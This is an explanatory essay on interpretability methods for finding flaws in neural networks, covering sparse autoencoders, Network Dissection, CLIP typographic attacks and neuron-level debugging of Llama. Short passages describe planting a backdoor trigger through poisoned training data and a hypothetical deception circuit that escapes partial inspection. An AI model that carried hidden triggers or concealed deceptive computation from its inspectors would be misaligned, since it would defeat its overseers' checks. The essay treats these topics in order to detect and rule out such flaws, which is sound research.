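# Finding flaws in AI systems by looking inside them, and the limits of inspecting one unit at a time

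## Neurons, features and the ways to inspect them

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Engineers choose a training procedure and a set of examples, and the procedure automatically adjusts the weights until the program does well on the examples. A person reading the weights would learn almost nothing about why the network gives the answers it does. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain those answers. One of its oldest practices is to pick a single part inside a trained network and find out what makes it active. Researchers do this partly from curiosity and partly to catch defects that ordinary testing has missed.

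Ordinary testing means running a network on inputs with known answers and counting the errors. But two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that one network may rely on cues that hold up in new conditions while another relies on a shortcut that happens to work on the test. The test score cannot distinguish the two, but inspecting their internals might. Even if inspection finds real flaws in practice, it may not be possible to explain everything a large network does by examining it part by part.

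### From one neuron to a direction

A neuron is the smallest computing element of a network. It takes in numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products (usually with a constant, the bias) and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. The number that comes out is the neuron's activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a toy case with three inputs, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and a neuron whose weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01:

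ReLU(0.34 × 0.2 − 0.02 × 0.4 + 1.01 × 0.6) = ReLU(0.666) = 0.666

A second neuron has the same inputs but different weights, and its activation is about 1.57. A third has only negative weights, so its sum is about −3.02 and its activation is 0. The three neurons form a layer, and their activations (0.67, 1.57, 0) are the inputs to the next layer.

Networks for images are often convolutional, meaning that a small grid of weights slides across the picture and computes the same kind of weighted sum at every position, so the output is a map of numbers. Feucht and Bau note that some researchers call the whole map a neuron, while others call it a channel and use "neuron" for a single position in it, so "channel" is the clearer name for the map.

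Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are nearly all transformers. A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness". Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers that the layers then rewrite step by step. Attention components bring in information from other tokens, so that the vector for "bat" can lose its animal side if "baseball" came earlier. Feed-forward components work on each token's vector separately, and it is their inner elements that people usually mean by the neurons of a language model. For a token vector h, the standard feed-forward component computes

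W₂ · σ(W₁ · h + b₁) + b₂

where σ is the nonlinear function. Each row of W₁ is one neuron, just as in the toy case, and W₂ turns the activations into an update to the token's vector. A neuron in a language model therefore has one activation per token.

The word "unit" covers more than neurons. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) defines a unit as a smaller part of a network that can have a meaning of its own, and more generally as any quantity that takes a single value for a given input. This includes neurons, as well as channels when each map is read one position at a time or reduced to one number.

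A direction can also be inspected as a unit. A layer of d neurons produces d numbers, which give a point in a d-dimensional space called the layer's activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space, but a researcher can also measure the point along any other direction. To do this, the researcher chooses a list φ of d numbers whose squares sum to 1, multiplies each by the matching activation, and adds the results. With φ = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the toy layer gives 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.8 × 1.57, or about 1.66, which is a single number that combines the activations of two neurons.

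### Features and sparse autoencoders

Researchers look at slanted directions because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because networks store more concepts than they have neurons, so the concepts overlap. If so, the better unit to inspect is a feature, which is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept and is usually spread over many neurons. Barez and colleagues use a looser definition that includes curved shapes as well as straight directions, but they also add stricter conditions. A feature's activation must predict the presence of the concept, and it must causally affect the behaviour connected with that concept. The causal condition is demanding, and they warn that many of the features researchers have extracted may be non-causal or illusory.

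To find features without knowing in advance what to look for, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features chosen from a large learned set. It has two halves. The encoder turns the activation vector h into a list z of feature strengths, and the decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ from that list:

z = ReLU(W · h + b)

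ĥ = D · z

Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The list z is longer than h, by a factor of between 2 and 16 in the settings that Barez and colleagues report. Training adjusts W, b and D to make the following quantity small, averaged over the activations from a large body of text:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ · (|z₁| + |z₂| + … + |zₘ|)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. Counting the non-zero strengths would express the aim better, but the count doesn't change when the strengths change slightly, so it can't guide training.

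To see what the penalty does, suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4) and the dictionary holds three features: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two features, with strengths 3 and 4, reconstruct the activations exactly, at a penalty of 7λ. The third feature alone, with strength 5, also reconstructs them exactly, at a penalty of only 5λ, so training favours the description with one active feature. However, the penalty also makes strengths too small. With λ = 0.1, the total loss is lowest when the third feature has strength 4.95 instead of 5, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the added reconstruction error. Researchers call this shrinkage, and newer variants avoid it, for instance by keeping only the k largest strengths and setting the rest to zero. Another problem is that training could halve a feature's strength, and therefore its penalty, by doubling the length of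 its decoder column, with no gain in sparsity. Designers usually prevent this by holding every column at length 1.

An SAE is a second network trained to reproduce the activations of one layer of the original model. A low reconstruction error shows that the SAE can copy those activations, but not that the original model computes with the SAE's features. The features are also unlabeled numbers, so a person or another model still has to find out what each one stands for.

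### Four ways to inspect a unit

The simplest way to inspect a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most. A researcher runs a large set of images or texts through the network, records the unit's activation on each, sorts the list and looks for what the top dozen or so have in common. Early researchers did this by eye. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) instead used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each neuron. They then had a language model predict the neuron's activations from that explanation alone, and scored the explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activations.

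A unit's top examples can make an overly broad description seem correct. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a unit is active only on the dogs and the cat, "pet" is the right description. But "animal" fits those three pictures equally well, so a person who sees only them has no reason to prefer "pet". To distinguish between the two descriptions, the person also needs to see pictures that don't activate the unit.

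The second way, called feature visualisation or activation maximisation, needs no collection of examples. It synthesises an input that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Dumitru Erhan proposed it in 2009, as Feucht and Bau recount. The procedure starts from random noise and holds the network's weights fixed. It repeatedly calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the unit's activation, then adjusts every pixel in the direction that raises it. A limit on the overall size of the input keeps the pixel values from growing indefinitely. On a network trained on handwritten digits, Erhan's method produced lines and curves in particular positions for neurons in early layers and whole digits for neurons in late ones. Chris Olah's 2017 refinement became the basis for a public website with a picture for every unit of several networks.

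A synthesised image contains mainly what raises the unit's activation, including patterns that no photograph in the collection shows, whereas a photograph always contains many irrelevant things too. However, somebody still has to interpret the synthesised image, which can be strange. Text is also harder to synthesise this way than pictures, because a word cannot be changed in small steps.

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, set out to take the guesswork out of naming. Their method matches each unit of an image network against a fixed list of concepts. They began by merging several image collections in which people had marked what is where, mostly pixel by pixel: 584 kinds of object, 234 parts of objects, and assorted scenes, materials, textures and colours. They ran every image through the network and recorded each channel's map of activations. For each channel they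 set a threshold so high that the channel exceeds it at only 0.5% of positions, enlarged the map to match the image's labels, and kept the region above the threshold. Call that region M, and call the region that people marked for some concept L. The score is the intersection over union,

IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

that is, the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one, with both counts summed over the relevant images. If a unit marks 100 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 150 and the two share 50, the IoU is 50 / 200 = 0.25. With whole pictures in place of pixels, the same formula settles the case of the pet unit:

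| Description | Share of the active pictures it fits | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 |

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as a detector for a concept when the IoU passed 0.04, and if several concepts passed, they kept the one with the highest IoU. This threshold is low enough that two regions of equal size pass it once they share about 8% of their area, so a unit labeled a "lamp detector" may also mark much besides lamps. Among the units that people could describe in the network AlexNet, human raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the last convolutional layer and 37% in the first, compared with 91% and 82% of the labels that people had written.

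In the same work, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units are worth inspecting by applying a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rotation mixes the units into 256 new directions without losing any information. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, so the network's own units line up with human concepts far better than arbitrary directions do. The test did not compare them with well-chosen directions, which an SAE searches for.

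The method is weak at finding flaws because it depends on a list of labelled concepts. A unit that responds to something outside that list cannot score well, however clear its meaning, and the cue behind an unexpected error is quite likely to be one that nobody thought to label. The later study *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) applied the approach to image generators as well as classifiers, using a separate segmentation model in place of the hand-drawn labels.

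All three methods show what a unit's activity correlates with, but not what it causes. In an example from OpenAI's summary of the GPT-4 work, a neuron that activates on full stops might be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might be adding one to a count of sentences. Researchers have to intervene to tell which. In ablation, they set the unit's activation to zero, or to its average, and compare the output before and after. In steering, they raise or lower the activation while the model runs and observe how its behaviour changes. *GAN Dissection* (2018), for example, switched off growing sets of "tree" units in a network that generates pictures of churches and measured how much tree was left. It compared units picked for their overlap with trees against units picked for their measured effect on trees, since a unit can match a concept without producing it.

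An explanation such as "this neuron stands for trees" implies that the neuron is active on all and only the inputs that involve trees, and that it carries the concept's influence to the output. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tests these two claims separately. Even GPT-4's most confident explanations did badly on both.

### Kinds of flaw

Writers on this subject use several words for what an inspection might turn up, and they are not interchangeable.

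A bug is a mistake in how people built or trained the system. For example, the script that loads pictures into a parcel-sorting network might swap red and blue for one model of camera. A unit that normally responds to red hazard stickers would then fail to respond to them in that camera's pictures until someone corrected the script.

A model can learn a spurious correlation even when its code has no faults. It then relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in the training data but isn't a reason for it. Suppose a laboratory photographs diseased leaves on blue paper and healthy ones on white. A network trained on these photographs can score perfectly by detecting blue paper, but it will fail to recognize diseased leaves in a field.

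A failure mode is a describable class of inputs on which a model goes wrong in the same way, whatever the cause. For example, a translation model might drop the second "not" from any sentence with two negations. A spurious correlation often shows up as a failure mode. In the leaf example, the failure mode covers every diseased leaf that is not on blue paper.

Another flaw is the trojan, or backdoor, which somebody plants during training so that the model misbehaves when a chosen trigger appears. For example, a dishonest contractor might add a few hundred weak applications to a loan-screening model's training data, each containing the phrase "with autumn greetings" and marked as approved. The model then approves weak applications that contain the phrase and treats all others normally. Random testing will almost never include the phrase, so trojans are a good case for looking inside the model.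 They are also convenient for research, because whoever plants the flaw knows what an inspection should find.

### Finding flaws and ruling them out

A strange-looking unit suggests a flaw but doesn't prove one. If a unit in the leaf network responds to blue paper, the researcher still has to put a healthy leaf on blue paper and see whether the network's classification changes. If it does, the flaw is confirmed, however much of the network remains unexamined.

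An inspection that finds no flaw doesn't show that the model has none, because it covers only the parts somebody inspected, and only to the extent that the inspection got them right. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which a team analyses 30% of a model's computations and announces that it found no circuit (a set of connected units that together compute something) for deception. The circuit may be in the other 70%. In another example, a safety team checks the 1,000 SAE features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour, finds nothing and declares the model safer, while features with harmless-sounding descriptions contribute to the deception. The survey recommends that anyone who reports a clean result also state what fraction of the model they examined and with which tools.

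Even small models have many neurons. GPT-2 XL, whose neurons Bills and colleagues explained, is tiny by the standards of 2026 but has 307,200 of them. At one minute per neuron, a person working eight hours a day would need 640 working days to inspect them all. If a team inspected a random tenth of them and never misread one, it would have a 90% chance of missing a flaw visible in only one neuron, and about a 35% chance of missing a flaw visible in each of ten neurons. If the flaw lies in how neurons combine and isn't visible in any single neuron, inspecting all 307,200 one by one would not find it.

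Testing a model from the outside can also reveal misbehavior, but no finite set of test inputs proves that the model never misbehaves. Barez and colleagues therefore list verifying the absence of a capability among the tasks that most need internal analysis. Partial coverage also limits this task the most, and according to the survey, current methods explain only a fraction of what models do.

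## Flaws found by looking inside image classifiers

An image classifier takes a picture and computes a score, called a logit, for every class on a fixed list. Its answer is the class with the highest logit. Many researchers train and test classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with 1,000 classes. Some of the classes are narrow. For example, "frying pan" and "wok" are separate classes, and so are "grey whale" and "great white shark". Between 2019 and 2021, several groups looked inside classifiers, predicted that a particular change to a picture would produce a particular wrong answer, and then made the change to test the prediction. The networks are old by 2026 standards, but these are still some of the best-documented cases of people predicting an error from a network's internals.

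### Pasting the wrong clue into a picture

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, studied InceptionV1, the network that won ImageNet's classification contest in 2014. They considered single neurons a poor guide because a network rarely uses one in isolation, so they mapped the combinations of activations that occur in practice. They ran a million training photographs through the network and recorded the activations of all the neurons in a layer at one random position in each photograph. Each record is a point in the layer's activation space, which they flattened with a standard algorithm into a two-dimensional map that places similar records close together. They then laid a grid over the map, averaged the records in each square, and used feature visualisation to generate an image from each average. In the resulting "activation atlas",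 each square represents a direction in activation space rather than a single neuron.

They also estimated which classes each square supports. For a record with activations h₁, h₂ and so on, and a class c, the estimate is

attribution = h₁ · ∂(logit of c)/∂h₁ + h₂ · ∂(logit of c)/∂h₂ + …

Attribution to a class is calculated by multiplying each activation by how fast the class's logit rises with it, then adding the products. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations 3 and 1. If the rates for "wok" are 0.5 and 0, the attribution to "wok" is 1.5. If the rates for "frying pan" are 0.1 and 0.4, its attribution is 0.7, so this combination of activations favours "wok" by 0.8. For pairs of similar classes, Carter and colleagues arranged the squares by this difference, with those favouring one class on the left and those favouring the other on the right.

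The comparison of frying pans and woks mostly showed differences a cook would expect, such as the wok's rounder, deeper shape. But some squares on the wok side looked like noodles. The researchers suspected that the training set contained more woks with noodles than frying pans with noodles. If so, the correlation between noodles and woks would be spurious, and adding noodles to a photograph of a frying pan should make the network more likely to answer "wok". According to OpenAI's summary, noodles in the corner of the picture fooled the network 45% of the time.

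In a comparison of grey whales and great white sharks, one square on the shark side showed a pattern that could be either a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth or the red stitching on a baseball. In the network's last layer, the matching pattern supported various kinds of ball, most strongly "baseball". So the researchers added a small baseball to a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". When they enlarged the baseball, the answer became "baseball". Similarly, a round, shiny, metallic pattern that favoured "scuba diver" over "snorkel" also strongly supported "steam locomotive", apparently because the network used one detector for both air tanks and engines.

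The noodle and baseball examples show different kinds of flaw. Noodles tend to appear with woks in photographs, so the network learned a real but unreliable correlation. The baseball error occurs because baseballs and sharks, which are unrelated, share a detector, and anything that activates it counts as evidence for both.

Carter and colleagues tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 ImageNet pictures of the class they wanted to disguise. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 2 pictures out of 5, or about 1 in 2 when the researchers could use the best of the four corners and the most effective size. They also pasted in patches of random noise as a control, since a patch might work merely by covering part of the original object. OpenAI's summary gives a rate as high as 93% for some patches that exploit a shared detector, but the 2-in-5 figure is a better guide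 to how often a patch suggested by the atlas works on an ordinary picture. The researchers also warned that not every pair of classes yields such a patch, that some icons in the atlas had no effect when they tried them, and that they had tested only one network.

An atlas still requires a person to look at a synthesised picture and decide that it resembles noodles. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) returned to single neurons and replaced this judgement with a formula. It built on Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues' method of giving each unit the label that overlaps best with the places where the unit is active. The paper let labels combine through AND, OR and NOT, and kept the same score, the intersection over union (IoU).

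Including NOT in a label can make it match a unit more closely. Suppose a unit is active on 100 pixels, and 90 of them lie within the 300 pixels that people marked as water. The IoU for "water" is 90 / 310, or 0.29. Now suppose that 200 of the water pixels are blue, and the unit is active on only 10 of those. For "water AND NOT blue", the overlap is 80 pixels and the union is 120, so the IoU rises to 0.67, because the unit mainly detects water that isn't blue.

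There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas built them up one concept at a time. They kept the ten single concepts with the highest IoU, extended each by another concept, and again kept the best ten. They applied this search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18, a network that classifies scenes such as corridors and swimming holes. Network Dissection labels one of these units "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The unit's ten-concept formula, with an IoU of 0.17, describes a detector for sports fields in general that leaves out football fields. Mu and Andreas read the formulas of 128 randomly chosen units and judged that 69% of the units had a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% were polysemantic, with at least some unrelated concepts.

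The formulas are still rough. Across all 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Even with the longer formulas, the region matching the formula and the region where a typical unit is active share only about a tenth of their combined area.

Even so, some of the formulas were good enough to predict errors. The units in this layer feed the final scores directly, so the weight between a unit and a class shows how strongly the unit supports that class. Mu and Andreas looked for units with a large weight and a formula that didn't fit the class. One of the units that contributed most to "swimming hole" responded to water that isn't blue. When they turned the water in a photograph blue, the answer changed to "grotto". Several other networks trained on the same photographs made the same mistake, which suggests that it came from the data. A unit that supported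 "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the answer from "corridor" to "clean room". The other networks didn't make this mistake, so it seems to be an accident of the network they inspected.

Mu and Andreas present these as examples and give no success rate over many photographs, though they did vary the size and position of the pasted pictures. The igloo worked fairly reliably unless it was very small, while a patch meant to change the classification from street to fire escape was less reliable. This is weaker evidence than the test on 1,000 pictures per class, although the agreement between networks partly makes up for that in the swimming-hole case.

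### Neurons that respond to written words

In early 2021 OpenAI announced CLIP, a system trained on pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. One part processes images and another processes text, and training pushed the two parts to give matching outputs for a picture and its caption. A user can therefore make a new classifier just by typing the names of the classes.

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, inspected the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder using feature visualisation, the photographs that most activated each neuron, and pictures of printed English words. They found 76% of a random sample of 50 neurons interpretable (95% confidence interval 64% to 88%). Another 18% were polysemantic but had recognisable parts, and they could not interpret the remaining 6%.

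Many neurons responded to a subject in whatever form it appeared. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, a post that accompanied the research, describes a neuron that is active for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. Another responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. If that neuron supports the answer "piggy bank", then writing dollar signs across a photograph of something else should make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. When the researchers tried this with a photograph of a dog, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

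They called this a typographic attack. It needs no software, and a handwritten note is often enough. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod after someone attached a note with the word "iPod" to it.

To measure how often the attack works, Goh and colleagues placed the same text at eight fixed positions on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. They found the words by looking through neurons that seemed sensitive to text and by trying short ImageNet class names by brute force. They counted an attack as successful only if the answer changed to the target class. Without any added text, CLIP with a simple classifier on top was right on 74.2% of the photographs.

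| Text added | Intended wrong answer | How the researchers found the text | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | reading neurons | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | trying class names | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | reading neurons | 46.5% |
| three dollar signs | piggy bank | reading neurons | 36.4% |

The flaw is real, but it is less clear how much credit inspection deserves for finding it. Trying class names requires no access to the network's internals, and the word "shark" did better than two of the three texts that came from reading neurons. But "meow" and the dollar signs aren't class names, so that search would never have tried them. The idea for the attack also has mixed origins. According to the list of contributions in the published article, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it was learning to read, and he proposed attacks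 with text after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Reading the neurons showed why the attack works and supplied some of the best words for it, but somebody would quite possibly have thought of writing on the pictures without doing so.

The same inspection found neurons that seem to reflect prejudices. OpenAI lists a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and one that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. Goh and colleagues examined the link between Islam and terrorism further by comparing the layer's activations for pictures of different words, after subtracting the average over many words. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of activations point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. For "Terrorist", the closest word that didn't itself contain "terror"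 was "Muslims", at 0.52. The evidence for the association therefore doesn't depend on how we interpret one neuron. But the test used pictures of words, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP would misjudge a photograph of a person. These findings are leads to test before using the system, unlike the written-label error, whose rate has been measured.

OpenAI researchers noticed that CLIP could often recognise that their own photographs came from San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood. They looked for a San Francisco neuron but found none, and the ability didn't break down neatly into neurons for things like "California" and "city". They concluded that the information must lie in a direction across many neurons or in some more complicated shape. Someone who checked every neuron in the layer for a flaw to do with San Francisco would therefore find no single neuron for the city to examine.

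Later researchers automated the process of using what a neuron responds to to create misleading pictures. They broke CLIP neurons down into the concepts that activate them, looked for unrelated concepts that share a neuron, and generated images combining those concepts to cause a wrong answer. This method can produce many examples like the shark and the baseball. Research on written-word attacks also continued into 2025, including on the harder case where an attacker has to fool a model across a whole set of pictures without using the same text twice.

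### From striking cases to counts

The noodle and piggy bank examples are memorable partly because researchers chose them, and they don't show how common such flaws are. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) tried to count these flaws by applying the same method to hundreds of classes.

They wanted neurons that people could interpret easily, so they inspected a robust network. Its trainers had repeatedly shown it pictures with small alterations designed to fool it, until such alterations had less effect. Earlier work had found that neurons in robust networks often correspond to things people can see. The network was a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 neurons in the layer just before the class scores. Singla and Feizi ranked these neurons for each class by

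importance = average activation on pictures that the network puts in the class × weight from the neuron to the class

A neuron with an average activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3 has an importance of 0.6. It ranks above a neuron with an average activation of 0.5 and a weight of 1, which has a stronger connection but contributes only 0.5 on a typical picture. Selecting the top five neurons for each of 232 classes gave 1,160 neuron-class pairs.

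For each pair, five paid crowd workers saw the five pictures that activated the neuron most, heatmaps showing where in each picture it was active, and versions of the pictures altered to activate it more. The altered versions help when a heatmap covers two things. In one case, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires of its cage, and the alteration strengthened the wires. The workers then said whether the neuron's pattern belonged to the main object, a separate object or the background. If most of them chose the main object, the feature counted as core. Otherwise it counted as spurious, as with the fingers that tend to appear in photographs of sticking plasters.

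The workers judged 1,000 of the pairs to be core and 160 to be spurious. Of the 232 classes, 93 had at least one spurious feature, and all five features were spurious for "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt".

The next step was to find out whether classifiers actually depend on these cues. For each pair, Singla and Feizi collected the 65 training pictures of the class with the highest activations and used the neuron's map of activity as a mask. To check that the masks still marked the right thing, they showed workers the strongest and weakest of these pictures for each of the 160 spurious features, and for 152 of them most workers said that the highlighted pattern was the same. They then added noise to a picture x in proportion to the mask m:

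x + σ · (z × m)

where z is random noise, the multiplication is pixel by pixel, and σ sets the strength. The mask is close to 1 where the neuron is active and close to 0 elsewhere, so the noise falls mainly on the feature under test. At σ = 0.25 a person can still easily see what the picture shows. A classifier that recognises ducks by the duck should barely notice noise on the pond.

The test used an ordinary ResNet-50, not the robust network whose neurons the workers had judged. For the class "drake", it classified 95.4% of the clean pictures correctly, but it was recognising drakes largely by their surroundings. Noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5%, while noise on any core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6%.

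In 34 of the 93 classes with a spurious feature, noise on some spurious feature reduced accuracy by at least 20% more than noise on some core feature. This criterion is fairly lenient, because a class with one spurious and four core features meets it if any one of the four comparisons does. But the averages also suggest that the networks relied on spurious features. In all four standard networks that Singla and Feizi tested, noise on spurious regions reduced accuracy about as much, on average, as noise on core regions.

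The drake case also shows how such a flaw can go undetected in ordinary testing, since most of the test photographs probably show ducks on water too. Some earlier methods looked for neurons associated with misclassified pictures, but Singla and Feizi point out that these methods miss any cue that leads to correct answers. Accuracy on clean images was 100% for two of their classes, "triumphal arch" and "ostrich". With heavy noise added to the spurious regions, accuracy was still about 40% for the arches but almost zero for the ostriches.

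There may be more spurious features than the 160 that Singla and Feizi counted. They inspected only five of the 2,048 neurons for each class, and they found more spurious features in the fourth- and fifth-ranked neurons than in the higher-ranked ones, which suggests that inspecting more neurons would have turned up more. Their method also can only find cues that a heatmap can mark. They acknowledge that it might fail for attributes such as gender or race, which aren't confined to one part of the image.

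Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, measured how much is missed by looking at only a few neurons per class. In an ordinary classifier, each class score is a weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer before it, 2,048 in a ResNet-50. When they switched off all but the ten neurons with the largest weights for each class, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 74.0% to 58.5%. When they switched off only those ten, it was still 55.2%. So the top ten can classify many images on their own, but the rest of the layer does nearly as well without them. In a robust ResNet-50, the kind of network whose neurons Singla and Feizi inspected, accuracy was 61.2% with all the neurons, 29.0% with only the top ten and 34.7% without them. The two studies rank neurons slightly differently, but inspecting five per class clearly leaves out much of what determines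 the answer.

Wong and colleagues' remedy was to change the network so that a short list is enough. They left every earlier layer alone and fitted a new final layer, choosing its weights β to minimise

prediction error + λ · ((1 − α)/2 · Σβ² + α · Σ|β|)

This is a standard statistical method called the elastic net. The number λ sets the overall strength of the penalty on weights, and α divides that penalty between their squares and their absolute values. As in a sparse autoencoder, the penalty on absolute values drives most of the numbers to exactly zero, and a neuron whose weight is zero has no effect on that class. The resulting classifier used about 20 to 30 neurons per class. Accuracy fell from 74.0% to 72.2% on ImageNet, and from 83.3% to 77.4% on a small set of ten scene classes.

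With the sparse layer, the network reached 69.8% accuracy using only the top ten neurons and 10.8% using all the others. The sparse layer also helped people predict the network's scores. Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers five neurons, chosen at random from those that mattered for a class, without naming the class. They then asked which of three pictures the network would score highest for that class. The workers were right 63% of the time with the sparse layer and 36% with the original one, compared with 33% for guessing.

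The researchers then used the shorter lists to look for spurious cues. Workers described what the pictures that most activated a neuron had in common and said whether it was part of the object or of its surroundings. They marked a chain-link fence as a spurious cue for "ballplayer" and water as one for "snorkel". When the researchers edited fences and water into photographs of other things, the sparse classifier changed its answer to "ballplayer" or "snorkel". They report that such edits worked consistently, but they give only examples and no success rate.

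They also looked for the neurons behind the sparse classifier's errors on ImageNet. For more than 30% of the errors, setting a single neuron to zero was enough to correct the answer. To test whether people could recognise what had activated the neuron, they showed workers the misclassified picture and a visualisation of the top neuron for the wrong class, without telling them either class. The workers found the neuron's pattern in the picture about 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a randomly chosen neuron. So in most of these errors, the picture did contain something that looked like the wrong class.

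The drawback is that the person is now inspecting a different classifier from the one somebody may already be using. The edited fences and water caused errors with the original final layer only in some cases. A developer who deploys the sparse version gets a network that is easier to check but slightly less accurate. If the developer keeps the original instead, each flaw suspected from the sparse version must be tested on it.

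### Missed flaws and the alternative of plain testing

A success rate measures how often a confirmed flaw matters, but not how many flaws the inspection missed, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in InceptionV1 or CLIP. Researchers who plant flaws in a model can count how many an inspection misses, but only for the kinds of flaws they thought to plant.

It is also hard to know whether ordinary testing would have found the same errors, because none of these studies compared inspection with an equal amount of work using ordinary test pictures. Some evidence favours methods that don't require anyone to understand the network. One such method is to have a computer optimise a small image, called an adversarial patch, to produce a chosen wrong answer. Carter and colleagues admit that these patches work far more reliably than their own patches of noodles and baseballs. They also think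 a different approach would probably be better for finding patches like theirs systematically.

But an optimised patch usually doesn't look like any recognisable object, so it shows that the network can fail without showing its developers what to fix. The noodle example suggests a fix, which is to collect photographs of frying pans with noodles in them. Researchers also got the ideas for these tests from inspecting the network. Anyone could easily test a classifier on ducks standing on grass, but they would first have to suspect that it relies on water to recognise ducks. The baseball is a better example, since it is hard to imagine a tester thinking to add one to a photograph of a whale.

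## Flaws found by looking inside language models

Anyone can check the baseball finding by pasting a baseball into another photograph. Faults in a language model are harder to isolate, because an answer usually depends on the whole prompt rather than on one object that a tester can add or remove. Most researchers have therefore started with a known wrong answer. They look for units that are unusually active when the model gives that answer, then change those units and see whether the answer changes.

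Claims about a unit's role in an error differ a lot in strength. A researcher may claim only that the unit was active during the error, or that changing the unit changes the output. Showing that the unit explains the error takes much more evidence. The unit should account for the same error in other prompts, and no other explanation should account for it as well.

### Bible verses and the number 9.11

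In 2024, several language models answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is larger. That October, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used this mistake to demonstrate Monitor, a tool that shows which neurons are active on a prompt and lets the user switch them off. The demonstration used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small chat model whose weights Meta had published.

Monitor needs a description of every neuron in advance. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) released a full set for this model in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026), which applies the same system to ethical questions, describes the steps. They largely follow the method that Bills and colleagues used on GPT-2 XL, except that the software generates several candidate descriptions for each neuron and keeps the one that best predicts its activations. A model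 trained for the purpose writes the descriptions instead of GPT-4. It has only 8 billion weights, so it takes little compute to run, and Choi and colleagues report that its descriptions are about as good as a human expert's on automated measures.

Monitor also groups the active neurons by meaning. A language model shortens each neuron's description, a second program turns the result into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm groups descriptions whose vectors point in similar directions. A language model then names each group and rates from 1 to 7 how alike its members are. Because the names are based on the neuron descriptions, a mistake in those descriptions can carry through to a group's name.

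For the question about 9.8 and 9.11, the groups of neurons were related to dates, including the attacks of September 11, and to Bible verses. This suggests that the model may have made the mistake because it treated the numbers as dates or verses, since September 11 comes after September 8 and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8. Switching off these neurons led the model to give the right answer. Steinhardt's conference talk that December, *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, presented Monitor as a way to understand why models make this error.

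The neurons were active, as far as we can trust their descriptions, and changing them changed the answer. It is less clear whether they caused the error, because a plausible explanation and a corrected answer are both fairly easy to get. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce a letter from the founders*, a user describes asking the same Llama model how many r's are in "berry". The model answered zero. Monitor showed neurons for currency and Indian cities, perhaps because "Rs" is short for rupees, and after the user suppressed them the model correctly answered two. But this is one prompt, and the user had been trying to fix letter-counting errors for some time. To show that the rupee neurons cause such errors, someone would have to suppress equally large groups of unrelated neurons for comparison, and test words unrelated to rupees.

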